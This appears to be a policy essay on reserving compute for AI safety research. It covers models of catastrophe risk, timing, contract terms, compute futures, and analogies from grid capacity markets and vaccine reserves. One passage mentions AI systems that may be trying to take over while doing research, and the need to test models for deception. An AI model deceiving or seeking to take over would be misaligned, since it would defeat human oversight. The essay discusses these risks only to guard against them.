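Here h is the danger of operating a model of a given capability for a month, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one. Raising S by 0.69 halves both from then on. H is the total danger over all the months, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan defines catastrophe as people irreversibly losing control over AI. At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent.

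A regulator then chooses the shares that make this probability as low as possible within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the lab.

### What a larger share achieves

If only customers give up compute, safety's share can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent under those limits. Keeping it at 14.8 percent throughout lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. A schedule that starts with more than a third of compute in safety and cuts that share to 5 percent by about month 15 lowers the probability to 51 percent. When Gan starts from a probability of 25 percent instead, the same kind of schedule lowers it to 14 percent.

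These results come from a scenario and are not a forecast. The 75 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgement, while surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. The effect of safety research is also an assumption. Gan chose σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75 to 40 percent, but nobody has measured such an effect. If safety research were a quarter as productive and the models just as dangerous, full speed would end in catastrophe 98 percent of the time, and the larger constant share would lower that only to 97 percent.

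The model is more useful for comparing reserves of different sizes. In the table, capability research stays at 50 percent and all the extra compute comes from customers.

| Services customers give up | Safety's share, if constant | Catastrophe, constant share | Catastrophe, most of it spent early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 58% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 41% | 36% |
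| 69.1% | 45.7% | 31% | 30% |

The first 10 extra points of compute cut the probability by 17 points, but cutting it by another 17 takes 16 more points of compute. Timing matters a good deal when the reserve is small and hardly at all when it is huge.

The same figures give the size of the reserve in hours. In a simpler schedule that Gan also tested, safety gets 25.8 percent of compute for roughly the first 12 months and 5 percent after that, which leaves a 52 percent probability. The hours beyond safety's usual 5 percent add up to about five and a half months of the lab's full compute at its starting size. The constant 14.8 percent schedule uses nearly six months' worth and leaves a 58 percent probability. Spending early therefore gives a better result with fewer hours, because the lab is still small when safety's share is large.

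For a lab that starts with a million chips running constantly, five and a half months is about 4 billion GPU-hours, or $11 billion at $2.74 an hour. The $100 million reserve in the earlier examples would cover less than 1 percent of that. A philanthropist can buy useful compute time for researchers outside the lab, but a reserve large enough to produce these results would have to come from the lab itself or from a government.

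### Whose compute it should be

Taking the extra compute from capability research slows the lab and gives safety knowledge longer to build up, which taking it from customers does not. In Gan's baseline, each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days and removes 25 percent more danger than a point taken from customers.

But the delay means customers get better models later. They also wait longer for the point when the lab no longer needs capability research and can turn half of its compute over to them. How much they lose by waiting depends on how much of that compute they could use. According to Gan, if they could use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's total compute once the period ends, taking safety compute from them does less harm than taking it from capability research. If they could use less, capability research should give up some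 compute as well.

This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research already takes more than 64 percent of compute, slowing it sacrifices so little that it should contribute the compute regardless of how much customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its compute went to uses other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, and at least 62 percent in 2025. The first minimum is above 64 percent and the second just below, though both include free users and internal use. For OpenAI in 2025, Gan cites an estimate that about half went to research and development. The answer may therefore differ between two labs in the same year. It also depends on how quickly customers stop benefiting from more compute, which Gan had to assume. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as in the baseline, taking a percentage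 point of compute from customers would reduce danger more than taking it from capability research, because a slower lab has each dangerous model for longer and learns little in that time.

At the baseline budget, the choice of source hardly matters. Letting the regulator also cut capability research gains at most 0.9 percentage points, while moving safety compute to the start gains 6.7. But in a lab that gives capability research 65 percent of its compute, cutting that research can gain up to 8.5 points, so the source could matter as much as the timing for a lab with Anthropic's 2026 accounts.

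If the contract guarantees only a number of hours, the lab decides whether to take them from customers or from capability research. Gan infers from Anthropic's filing that the company turns away paying customers to keep compute in research, which means it values an hour of research more than the revenue from selling that hour. Such a lab would presumably take the reserved hours from customers. A custodian that wants capability research to slow down would have to require that in the contract, for example by capping capability research's share of compute while the reserve is in use.

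### Early or late within crunch time

Gan proves that, under the model's main assumptions, safety compute should fall steadily relative to customer compute over the 18 months. This pattern could reverse only if the productivity of safety research grew by more than 5.5 percent a month and more than tripled over the whole period.

Early safety compute has two advantages in the model. Knowledge protects only against the danger still ahead, which early on is nearly all of it. Early safety work also takes less service away from customers, because a given share of compute provides less service when the lab is small and its models are weak. The second advantage is much larger for most of the period. Over the first 12 months at full speed, the danger still ahead falls by only 11 percent, while the service that customers get from an extra percentage point of compute becomes 2.7 times as valuable.

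A custodian whose only concern is safety might ignore the loss to customers. It should also examine the assumption that learning depends on safety's *share* of compute. A GPU-hour in month 12 is a quarter of the share it was at the start, so in the model it produces a quarter as much learning. That would be right if larger AI models need proportionally larger safety experiments. If learning depends on the number of hours instead, a later hour can be just as productive, and Gan finds that the growth of compute then no longer affects the comparison. The risk incurred while waiting is still a reason to spend sooner.

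A simplified test isolates that reason. It is an illustration based on Gan's equations. Suppose one hour of safety research now would remove a small fraction q of all later danger, and an hour at some later date would remove a fraction q′ of whatever danger is left by then. The hour now removes q × (total danger), and the later hour removes q′ × (danger still ahead). So waiting pays when

q′ / q > total danger / danger still ahead

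If 40 percent of the danger passes first, the right-hand side is 1 / 0.6, so the later hour must be worth more than 1.67 hours now. The table applies the test to Gan's scenario at full speed.

| Spending the hour in month | Danger already past | The later hour must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 1.03 hours now |
| 12 | 11% | 1.13 |
| 15 | 24% | 1.32 |
| 16.4 | 40% | 1.67 |
| 17 | 52% | 2.10 |
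| 17.5 | 69% | 3.26 |

Waiting to spend the compute does little harm for about a year and then great harm within weeks, because three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the period. A custodian could time its spending around this only if it knew when the period would end. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period's length range from 9 to 18 months, so a custodian that planned to spend in month 12 might find the period had ended in month 9.

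The test assumes that research produces results immediately. If results take three months, spending in month 12 requires a ratio of 1.31 instead of 1.13. The test also assumes that knowledge about today's models still applies to later ones, and it ignores changes in GPU prices and the difficulty of saving an hour of compute for later.

A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), drops two of these simplifications by comparing large blocks of research and letting old knowledge fade. The lab stops capability research for 12 months, gives that compute to safety research, and then resumes its old path a year late. If it does this at the start, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. No later start does better, even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period. If half of all early knowledge is useless by the end, the best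 start moves to month 2, but waiting until then gains almost nothing. Waiting clearly helps only when both happen together. The best start is then month 9, which leaves a 27 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for starting at once.

So a lab that starts too early loses about three points even in the case most favourable to waiting. Starting too late is worse, because from about month 17 such a pause raises the danger. The lab then spends a year with a model that is already dangerous and has little further risk left to protect against.

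The same paper also gives an idea of how much early safety work could do if the lab slowed down too. In one policy, the lab puts all of its compute into safety for seven and a half months before it develops anything stronger. Its compute has more than doubled by then, so it can repeat the full-speed path with 21 percent of the total instead of 50 percent and keep 40 percent on safety. The probability of catastrophe is then 8 percent, but customers lose 4.1 percent of five years' services, about eleven times what the 11.5 percent limit allows. A reserve can supply the compute for the research in such a plan, but only the lab or a government can order the delay.

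### Before crunch time starts

Both models begin when AI can already automate software engineering, so "early" means early in those 18 months. They don't cover the years before, but the simplified test suggests that if almost none of the danger comes before crunch time, even a small rise in the value of an hour justifies holding it until then, because the right-hand side is close to 1.

There are good reasons to expect the value of an hour of compute to rise, mainly because AI researchers improve. An hour that can run only a simple experiment today might later run a capable AI that designs and interprets its own experiments. People also see a problem more clearly as it gets closer. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) calls the difficulty of seeing it from a distance nearsightedness. Someone who works on a distant risk may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach,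 or may do work that others would have done anyway with better tools. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later. In the simplified test, a tenfold difference would justify waiting until 90 percent of the danger had passed.

But Ord wrote when experts expected roughly human-level AI in 25 to 35 years. Much less time remains now, and researchers can study systems that resemble the ones they worry about, so nearsightedness should be less of a problem. Ord also favoured gathering general-purpose resources early and leaving specialist research until later, except where the research requires a long series of steps that nobody can hurry. A compute reserve fits the advice about general-purpose resources well, because researchers can use it for whatever turns out to matter. The exception applies too, because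 even if a custodian releases a million chips at once, a project can't run five experiments at the same time when each depends on the one before.

A 2022 mathematical model of philanthropic spending on AI safety supports spending much sooner. Funders in the model start with money that earns interest. Each year they can spend some of it on research or on influence over AI developers, and the two together determine the chance that human-level AI goes well. Under the best schedule, funders usually spent between 5 and 35 percent of their money each year, while actual funders at the time were spending at most about 3 percent.

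The model's builders also tried adding a "fire alarm", a period shortly before the critical AI arrives in which funders know it is coming and can spend part of their remaining money. An alarm that let funders spend 10 percent of their money over six months improved the outcome score by 36 percent compared with no alarm, and one that let them spend 20 percent over a year improved it by 56 percent. Money kept for the end was therefore valuable, but the alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, which surprised the builders. They guessed that an alarm works like having more money at the start, because success becomes reachable and each further step towards it is worth more.

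How far this applies to compute depends on how much a larger research budget would help after the alarm. The builders assumed that doubling the budget then would speed up research by only 3.5 percent, compared with 23 percent before the alarm. They expected panic, and they thought only a few people inside the leading lab would have the access needed to do useful work. More money can't quickly increase their number. Reserved compute might get around the shortage by running AI researchers, and the builders accepted that late spending could have high returns if AI tools were very capable. But the reserve would also have to include access to the lab's best models.

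Philanthropists were still arguing about this in August 2026. A comment on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply to the philosopher Will MacAskill, quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks money saved for that moment will matter far less than money spent now. He expects that people will either have lost already or be winning with plentiful funds, and that the best opportunities will be gone in both cases. Cotra's crunch time is a third possibility, in which the outcome is still open and compute is very hard to get. Mowshowitz's argument applies less to a claim on compute hours bought in advance, because the claim protects against the shortage that makes late money less useful.

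Today's safety research could still be important even if AI does most of the work in the end. The post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes the common view that most of the relevant work will happen at crunch time and that present work is marginal. It says the view has a certain logic but suggests that people who hold it may be short of ideas. If AI researchers simply add their output to what humans have done, a few years of human work will soon be a tiny share of the total. But if good human groundwork multiplies what AI researchers can do, doubling that groundwork early is worth as much as doubling the compute reserve.

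Research on monitoring, testing and understanding AI systems almost certainly multiplies the value of the rest of the reserve, and it has to come first. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that labs need a way to rely on the research their AI systems produce. Without one, people must either check everything, which slows the work down, or trust systems that may be trying to take over. A large reserve spent on AI research that nobody can trust might achieve nothing, or do harm.

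A custodian should probably keep most of the hours until AI can do a large part of the research, then spend them within the following year or so, without saving many for the final months. Before that point, it should spend a smaller part on methods for checking research done by AI and on trial runs of the work it plans to do at scale. The exact split is guesswork, because no model covers both periods. Deciding whether crunch time has begun is a separate problem, and a reserve that opens only when an AI model passes some capability threshold could easily open late.

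### Committing before anyone knows what works

A lab that sets up a reserve now must fix its size without knowing how productive safety research will be. Gan tested this problem on 13 versions of how safety research might work and found that early commitment usually does little harm. The versions differ in how productive research is, and in some, knowledge fades as models get stronger or the danger continues after the 18 months. The regulator must use one constant division of compute for all 13, and picks the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall compared with what a regulator who knew the truth would have picked.

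In the ten versions where safety work does not speed up capability research, the fixed choice comes within 0.15 percentage points of the informed one at the 11.5 percent budget, and within 0.28 points at larger budgets. The regulator knows in advance what each share costs customers and how much delay it causes, because neither depends on how well safety research works. When safety research turns out weaker than hoped, the best share within the budget stays almost the same, although the remaining danger is much greater.

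In the other three versions, each unit of safety compute also advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would. This is realistic, since work on making a model follow instructions can also make it more useful. The shortfall then rises to as much as 5.9 points at the 11.5 percent budget and up to 8.4 points at larger budgets. The fixed share is too small because extra safety compute causes less delay and less loss to customers than the regulator expected. An informed regulator would have moved more compute into safety.

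This suggests that a lab can commit to a minimum reserve before learning which kind of safety research works best, and that the contract should let the custodian enlarge the reserve later. If measurements show that the safety work is also speeding up new models, the custodian would have grounds to ask the lab for more hours, taken from capability research. However, Gan's test covers only constant shares. If most of the reserve is used in the first year, there is less time to discover such an effect before the hours run out.

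## Reserving capacity by contract

A custodian or a lab that wants safety researchers to have compute in 2028 can sign a contract for it now. Cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity over the internet, already sell AI companies reservations worth billions of dollars. These contracts bind the buyer to pay much more strongly than they bind the seller to deliver once computing time has become very valuable. They also usually leave the buyer free to run work other than safety research.

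### From order to delivery

The simplest reservation is a short online booking. Amazon Web Services introduced a service for this, called Capacity Blocks, in October 2023. Customers could book between 8 and 512 H100s for 1 to 14 days, starting at most eight weeks ahead. In late 2024 Amazon raised the maximum length to about six months but kept the eight-week limit. Google Cloud announced a similar service in December 2023, at first offering blocks of 7 or 14 days, also up to eight weeks ahead. By 2025 it offered blocks of up to 90 days. Providers revise such terms often, but a booking window of weeks can't support a reserve that has to exist years in advance. Short bookings could help a custodian get compute quickly once crunch time has begun, if any capacity is still available.

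Buyers have to negotiate longer reservations, and each term of the contract can make the reserve stronger or weaker. A careful order starts by specifying the type and number of chips, the site where they will run, and the network that connects them. A large training run needs thousands of chips on one fast network, so 5,000 chips spread over ten sites can't do the work of 5,000 at one site.

The start date is harder to set. Amazon's and Google's bookings begin on a calendar date, but nobody knows when crunch time will come. A custodian could start a long reservation early and rent out the chips until researchers need them. Or it could buy the right to claim the hours at, say, 60 days' notice. That would cost extra because the seller would have to keep chips idle or rent them to customers who agree to leave at short notice.

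The contract also sets the length of the term and the prepayment. Amazon charges the whole price of a Capacity Block up front and does not let the customer cancel. Under larger contracts, the buyer usually pays part of the price in advance and the rest as the provider delivers. Prepayment helps the provider buy the chips, but the buyer may lose the money if the provider fails.

A guarantee of capacity is separate from a discount or an uptime guarantee. Google's committed-use discounts lower the price for customers who promise to pay for one or three years, but customers need a separate reservation to hold machines. An uptime guarantee covers how often machines work once the customer has them. A custodian with both could still find that the provider has no chips for it.

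Two further terms let the seller or the buyer change the deal. A right to substitute hardware lets the seller deliver a different chip of roughly equal power, which is convenient for the seller but may not suit the experiment. A right to transfer lets the buyer pass hours to somebody else. A custodian needs this right because it holds the hours for research groups that may not exist yet, but it could also use the right to sell the hours to a frontier lab.

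The last issue is termination. If a safety reservation let the seller terminate on ninety days' notice, as some of SpaceX's leases do, the seller could give notice as soon as rents rose, and the reserved compute would be lost just before it was needed.

### Paying for hours whether or not anyone uses them

Most large compute deals are take-or-pay contracts, in which the buyer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it:

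payment = price per hour × the larger of (hours agreed, hours used)

A buyer that agrees to 10 million hours at $2.74 an hour and uses 4 million still pays $27.4 million, or $6.85 per hour used.

The GPU rental company CoreWeave described such contracts in the prospectus for its March 2025 stock market listing. Committed contracts brought in 96 percent of its revenue in 2024. They typically ran for two to five years and averaged about four, and customers usually paid 15 to 25 percent of the total value in advance. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had $15.1 billion of contracted revenue still to come. In March 2025, OpenAI signed a contract with CoreWeave worth up to $11.9 billion and running to October 2030.

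That contract is slightly larger than the $11 billion reserve Gan's scenario implies for a lab starting with a million chips, so the market can already supply a reservation of that size and length if somebody is willing to pay for it.

Take-or-pay protects the provider's revenue. CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy chips, and lenders want to see that a customer must pay for them even if its plans change. The provider has no comparable interest in what the customer runs. Suppose a lab signs a take-or-pay contract for 10 million hours, announces that they are for alignment research, and two years later uses them to train a new model. The lab has paid every invoice, so the provider has no grounds for complaint, and the safety researchers were never parties to the contract.

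The contract also doesn't reduce the temptation to do this. Because the lab owes the money however it uses the hours, their price no longer affects its decision, and it will give them to whichever team it values most. In the earlier condition, take-or-pay doesn't change u, s or B, where B is what the lab loses by breaking its promise to the researchers. The contract does ensure that the lab has more compute than it would otherwise have bought, which makes the promise a little easier to keep.

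### What the buyer gets if the seller fails

Sellers sometimes deliver compute late. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer had not finished a data centre on time. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the affected customer had agreed to a later delivery schedule, so CoreWeave would keep the full value of the contract. That settlement is reasonable for a company that needs compute for many years, but if a safety team had a six-month crunch time, a six-month delay would mean the compute arrived only after the crunch time had ended.

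For smaller failures, cloud contracts provide service credits toward later bills. Amazon's standard agreement for its computing service has long offered credits of 10, 30 or 100 percent of the affected charges, depending on how far availability falls in a month. Credits suit a customer whose website went down for an afternoon, but they are nearly worthless to one whose provider has no chips left, because the customer can spend them only with that provider.

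Providers also cap the damages they may have to pay. Amazon's standard customer agreement has limited its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the preceding 12 months. Large customers can negotiate a higher cap, but a custodian that accepted standard terms could recover very little.

Suppose a custodian reserves 5,000 H100s for six months of crunch time. That is 21.9 million GPU-hours, which cost $60 million at $2.74 each. The custodian pays $12 million in advance and keeps the other $48 million to pay on delivery. When crunch time comes, the rent has tripled to $8.22 and the seller gives the chips to another customer. Replacing the hours would cost $180 million. The table shows how many hours the custodian can buy, assuming some are for sale.

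| What the seller provides | Money the custodian can spend | GPU-hours it can buy | Share of the reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service credits only | $48 million | 5.8 million | 27% |
| Refund of the prepayment | $60 million | 7.3 million | 33% |
| Refund, plus damages capped at the past year's payments | $72 million | 8.8 million | 40% |
| Refund, plus the full extra cost of replacement | $180 million | 21.9 million | 100% |

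In the third row, the seller earns $120 million more by renting to the other customer and pays $12 million in damages, so breaking the contract leaves it $108 million better off. Even the last row is too favourable, because it assumes the money arrives during crunch time. A lawsuit over $120 million could easily take longer than the six months the reservation was meant to cover.

Courts in the United States and England usually award money for a broken contract and seldom order the seller to perform it. They reason that a buyer with enough money can get the same thing elsewhere, and that judges are badly placed to supervise a business from day to day. Running a computing cluster for a customer the supplier no longer wants to serve is the kind of continuing work that judges prefer not to supervise.

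Courts have made exceptions in shortages, though. In *Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum*, during the oil crisis of 1973, an English court temporarily ordered a supplier to keep providing petrol to a chain of filling stations because the chain had little prospect of finding another source. In *Laclede Gas v Amoco Oil* (1975), a US appeals court ordered Amoco to keep supplying propane under a long-term contract. Propane was still on sale at the time, but the court doubted that Laclede could find another long-term supply. A custodian facing a sold-out compute market would have a similar argument, and an interim order could come quickly enough to be useful. But the custodian would still be asking a judge to take chips away from another customer, whose contract might be just as valid, so I would not design a reserve that depends on winning that argument.

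The contract could instead include a large penalty, but the law limits this too. US courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed payment that is far out of proportion to the buyer's expected or actual loss. English courts are more flexible and ask whether the payment is out of proportion to a legitimate interest of the buyer. A payment large enough to deter a lab or cloud provider may be far larger than any financial loss a research institute can prove.

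Courts can sometimes go further and award part of the breaching party's gain, as the US Supreme Court did in *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015). Nebraska had used more than its agreed share of a river's water, which was worth more on its farms than on those downstream in Kansas. Paying only for Kansas's loss would have left Nebraska with a profit, so the Court awarded Kansas $3.7 million for the loss and another $1.8 million of Nebraska's gain. But this was a dispute between two states over an agreement that Congress had approved, and commercial buyers can seldom count on such an award.

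### Compute futures

Compute futures are exchange-traded contracts whose value follows the future rental price of AI chips. They could protect a custodian against a price rise without requiring it to trust one cloud provider. On 11 August 2026, CME Group (2026) announced two, one for the H100 and one for the B200. Each follows a rental index published by the data company Silicon Data and represents a month's rent of one chip. *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (CME Group, 2026) defines that month as 730 GPU-hours and provides for monthly contracts up to 36 months ahead.

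The contracts settle in cash, so nobody receives computing time. If a custodian buys an H100 future at $2.74 an hour and the index is at $5.48 when the contract ends, the custodian receives $2.74 for each of the contract's 730 hours, or about $2,000. If the index has fallen to $1.37, the custodian pays about $1,000. In *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, Dina (2026) describes the natural traders as data centre operators, who would sell futures to lock in their income, and AI developers, who would buy them to limit their costs.

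A custodian would need 50,000 contracts to cover the 36.5 million hours in the earlier $100 million example. CME's planned non-member fees for buying the contracts and settling them in cash would total about $340,000. If the index doubles, the custodian gains $100 million on the futures and has $200 million to rent the same number of hours at the new price. If the index halves, the custodian loses $50 million, and the remaining $50 million still rents the same number of hours. The clearing house also makes it much harder for a seller to walk away when the price rises, because it stands between buyers and sellers and collects money from the losing side as prices move.

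This works only if the custodian can rent chips at the index price. If it has to pay 25 percent more than the index, it gets 29.2 million hours in each of these cases. A gap that large is quite possible, since prices for completed and advertised H100 rentals differed by 29 percent in October 2026. According to Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, the exchanges CME, ICE and Architect are building their contracts on different price benchmarks. If every provider has sold out, the custodian can't rent any compute with its $200 million.

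Futures also give a weaker signal about compute than about oil. If oil for delivery next year costs much more than oil today plus interest and storage, traders can buy oil now, store it and sell it forward, which pulls the two prices together. They can't do that with GPU-hours, which can't be stored. 杨's *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* describes research finding that the usual pricing rules for commodity futures therefore don't carry over directly. The price of a 2029 future reflects what traders expect and how much they want to be paid for the risk, and today's rent puts no firm limit on it.

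CME missed its planned start on 5 October 2026 because the CFTC was still reviewing the contracts. According to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), the CFTC told CME on 21 September that the contracts raised new or complex issues and extended the review by 45 days, to 9 November. On 11 November, a one-line report from the Chinese news service 财联社, *美国商品期货交易委员会据称推迟批准AI算力期货交易* (2026), said the CFTC had reportedly postponed approval. A week later, Srinivasan (2026), in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*, described the exchanges Nodal and Architect as still seeking permission for their contracts. As of early December, CME still appears to be waiting for approval.

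The CFTC's main worry is that providers could manipulate the index. Most rental deals are private, and the CFTC noted that some published prices are based partly on rates that providers post themselves. It asked how to stop a provider from moving an index by changing its posted rate or by steering capacity towards or away from a platform included in the index. A provider that had sold futures would profit from keeping the index low while charging more in private. That gap between the index and private prices would hurt a custodian. The CFTC's consultation, which closed on 20 October, proposed no new rules (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026, *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*) and drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

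The industry wants the CFTC to move faster. Lai (2026) reports in *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* that Ornn, which is developing compute futures with ICE, asked the agency to apply existing law flexibly. Bautzer (2026) reports in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned the long review when Kalshi already offered a similar product.

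Contracts that deliver compute hours may follow. The CFTC expects most early compute derivatives to settle in cash because delivery is difficult, but it also asked about swaps that deliver compute. Compute Desk, the company in Srinivasan's November report, raised $45 million partly to develop delivery technology. Until such contracts exist, a custodian could use futures to hedge the price but would still need a reservation to get the chips.

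### Clauses for a safety reservation

A contract for safety compute would need several terms that an ordinary reservation lacks. The wording below is illustrative, and lawyers would need to adapt it to the country and the parties.

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Named research beneficiary | The seller will provide the hours to the named institute, which may enforce this contract itself. Nobody may amend or end the contract without its written consent. |
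| Restricted use | The institute will use the hours only for the safety research defined in the schedule, and will not use them to improve a model's general capabilities for release. |
| No buy-back | Neither the lab nor any company it controls or works with may buy, borrow or otherwise use the hours, at any price. |
| Hardware upgrades | The institute may choose to receive newer chips, at the stated conversion rate, on the same terms as the seller's largest customer. |
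| Failure to deliver | For each missing hour, the seller will at once pay the current replacement price, from money already held as security. |

The beneficiary has to be a legal person separate from the lab. OpenAI's Superalignment team could not have sued OpenAI over the 20 percent of compute even if the pledge had been a contract, because a team inside a company has no legal existence of its own. An outside institute can sue if the contract clearly gives it that right. The bar on amendments is equally important because without it the lab and the cloud provider could agree to cancel the arrangement.

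Restricting what the compute is used for is harder, because safety research and capability research overlap. A narrow definition of safety research may exclude an experiment that turns out to matter, while a broad one lets almost any training run qualify. The contract's schedule could list kinds of work that clearly count, such as testing models for deception, and send disputed projects to a reviewer whom the lab doesn't pay. Reserving hours at a cloud provider also doesn't give researchers access to the lab's own models, so if the research needs them, the lab has to sign a separate agreement to provide them.

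The ban on buy-backs addresses a problem that arises only if the reserve succeeds. Suppose the 21.9 million hours that cost $60 million are worth $300 million to a lab at crunch time. The lab could offer the institute that sum, and the institute's directors might honestly believe they could do more good with the money. But they would be selling when money buys the least compute, and every hour would go to capability research. A strict ban could also waste hours that researchers are unable to use. To avoid this, the contract could let the institute pass spare hours to other safety groups, and rent them to ordinary customers before crunch time. Such rentals would still free some capacity elsewhere for the lab to hire, so the ban can't completely prevent the reserve from adding to the lab's compute.

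An upgrade clause gives researchers the right of substitution, which usually belongs to the seller. At September 2026 rents, 21.9 million H100-hours would convert into about 10.6 million B200-hours. If the contract fixes that rate now, one side will lose as rents change. If it uses rents at the time of conversion, both sides depend on the index that the CFTC is worried about. Sellers will charge for the option either way, and a custodian might accept fewer hours in return for newer chips.

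The failure clause is the one most likely to change the seller's behaviour. Tying the payment to the replacement price keeps it close to the buyer's real loss, so a court should have less reason to strike it down as a penalty. Holding the money as security lets the institute collect without waiting for a trial, and protects it if the seller goes bankrupt. The security has to rise with rents. In the example above, $60 million would have covered all the hours on the day of signing but only a third of them at crunch time. The contract should also settle what happens if a government order gives the chips to someone else, since sellers usually ask to be excused from paying in that case.

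## How electricity grids and vaccine makers reserve capacity they cannot store

Nobody appears to have tried such clauses on compute for safety research, but suppliers in two other industries are already paid to be ready for an emergency. Electricity grids can store only a little power, so some grid operators pay power stations to be available on the hottest and coldest days. Governments can't stockpile a vaccine against a disease that hasn't appeared yet, so they pay manufacturers to keep production lines ready. Both kinds of reserve have been tested in a real emergency, and a large part of the reserved capacity failed in both cases.

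### How a capacity market works

A power station normally earns money by selling electricity. One that runs for only a few days a year may not earn enough to stay open, even though the grid depends on it on those days. A capacity market pays it to be available. PJM Interconnection, which manages the grid for 65 million people in the eastern United States, runs its market in five steps:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand in a future year and adds a margin for breakdowns.
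2. It holds an auction, normally about three years ahead, and accepts the cheapest offers of capacity until it has enough.
3. The owners receive the auction price for every day of that year, whether or not PJM needs their stations.
4. In return, they must deliver power when PJM declares an emergency.
5. A station that delivers less than expected pays a charge for the shortfall, and PJM gives the money to stations that delivered more than expected.

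The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates PJM. FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement* (2023) lists only two excuses for a shortfall: the station was closed for maintenance that PJM had approved, or PJM had not scheduled it to run at that level.

In 2022, PJM set the charge by taking the yearly cost of a new power station, subtracting what the station would earn by selling electricity, and dividing the result by 30, the number of emergency hours PJM assumed in a year. A station that failed for 30 hours therefore owed about a year's net cost of a new one, even if the auction had paid it much less. The rules capped a station's charges for the year at one and a half times that net cost.

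### Winter Storm Elliott

On 23 and 24 December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought a sudden freeze to PJM's region, and power stations broke down just as demand rose. At the peak, 24 percent of generating capacity was unexpectedly offline, according to Utility Dive's summary of PJM's official report. Gas-fired stations made up about 70 percent of those outages. PJM had to plead with customers to use less electricity, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*, but it kept the power on. It had some spare capacity because it buys enough for the summer peak, which is usually higher than the winter one.

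PJM initially assessed about $1.8 billion in charges, equal to 45 percent of its total capacity payments that year. The charges fell on roughly 750 power stations and other resources, and would have taken 83 percent of the nearly $2.2 billion they had earned in capacity payments.

The owners filed 15 complaints with FERC. Some argued that PJM had misforecast demand, others that it had not followed its own emergency procedure or had penalised stations it never asked to run. FERC sent the parties to a settlement judge because it thought years of litigation could disrupt the market. They agreed to cut the charges by 31.7 percent, and FERC approved the deal on 19 December 2023, almost a year after the storm. The American Public Power Association puts the reduced total at about $1.25 billion. That is about 57 percent of what the penalised resources had earned for the year, so on average they kept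 more than two fifths of their yearly payment despite failing in the emergency.

The compromise reduced the bonuses of owners whose stations had done well, because the charges fund those bonuses. PJM (2023) admitted no violation of its rules, and FERC did not rule on most of the complaints, so the settlement leaves open whether the original charges were fair. It shows that penalties can be reduced after companies owe them, even when they are written into a federally approved rulebook. In July 2023, FERC also accepted PJM's proposal to narrow the definition of an emergency, which makes future charges less likely.

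The people who pay for readiness also object to the cost. After Pennsylvania's governor filed a complaint about high capacity prices, PJM agreed in January 2025 to lower its auction price cap by 35 percent (Office of Governor Josh Shapiro, 2025). The governor may well have been right about the prices, but anyone planning a reserve that needs a yearly payment should expect people to question it every year that nothing goes wrong.

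### Vaccine lines on standby

The European Union built its EU FAB network after COVID-19 to keep vaccine manufacturing capacity in reserve. In 2023, HaDEA, the agency that manages most EU health spending, announced contracts with four suppliers, including the US company Pfizer, to reserve capacity for three types of vaccine (*Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response*). The European Commission's 2025 review of its health emergency authority puts the cost at €160 million a year for six plants, which should be able to deliver up to 325 million doses a year in an emergency. That is about €0.49 a year for each dose of capacity, not including the vaccine itself.

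The companies keep their plants and use them for ordinary business until an emergency. Holmquist (2022) explains in *Manufacturing capacities for pandemic preparedness* that the yearly fee pays them to stay ready to start production. They have to keep their equipment up to date, train their staff and monitor their supply chains. In an emergency, the EU chooses a vaccine, signs a supply contract, activates the network and tells the plants to start manufacturing. The plants must then put this work ahead of their other work.

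According to CataloniaBio & HealthTech's *Reig Jofre and Zendal appointed by the EU to ensure vaccine production*, one of the contracts commits two Spanish companies for four years, and the EU can extend it to eight. One of them, Reig Jofre, reserves up to 30 percent of its new Barcelona plant's yearly capacity. The two companies promise to deliver the doses within twelve months of activation. A compute reserve that took twelve months to activate would miss most of an 18-month crunch time, but a data centre can switch customers in days if the software and staff are ready.

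EU FAB has not yet faced an emergency, so we can learn from it how to design a reserve, but not whether one will deliver. The EU seems satisfied with the design. The European Commission's *Preparing the EU for the next health crisis* (2025) includes plans to extend EU FAB to more products, and HERA, the Commission's health emergency authority, prepared a €34 million pilot for gloves and masks in 2026. Suppliers in the pilot also hold a stock of finished goods. When the EU buys from that stock, the supplier must either refill it or reserve an equal amount of production capacity. A compute reserve could copy this by keeping a small cluster in constant use for safety research. Researchers could expand their work on it immediately while the provider moved other customers off a larger cluster.

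### Emergent BioSolutions

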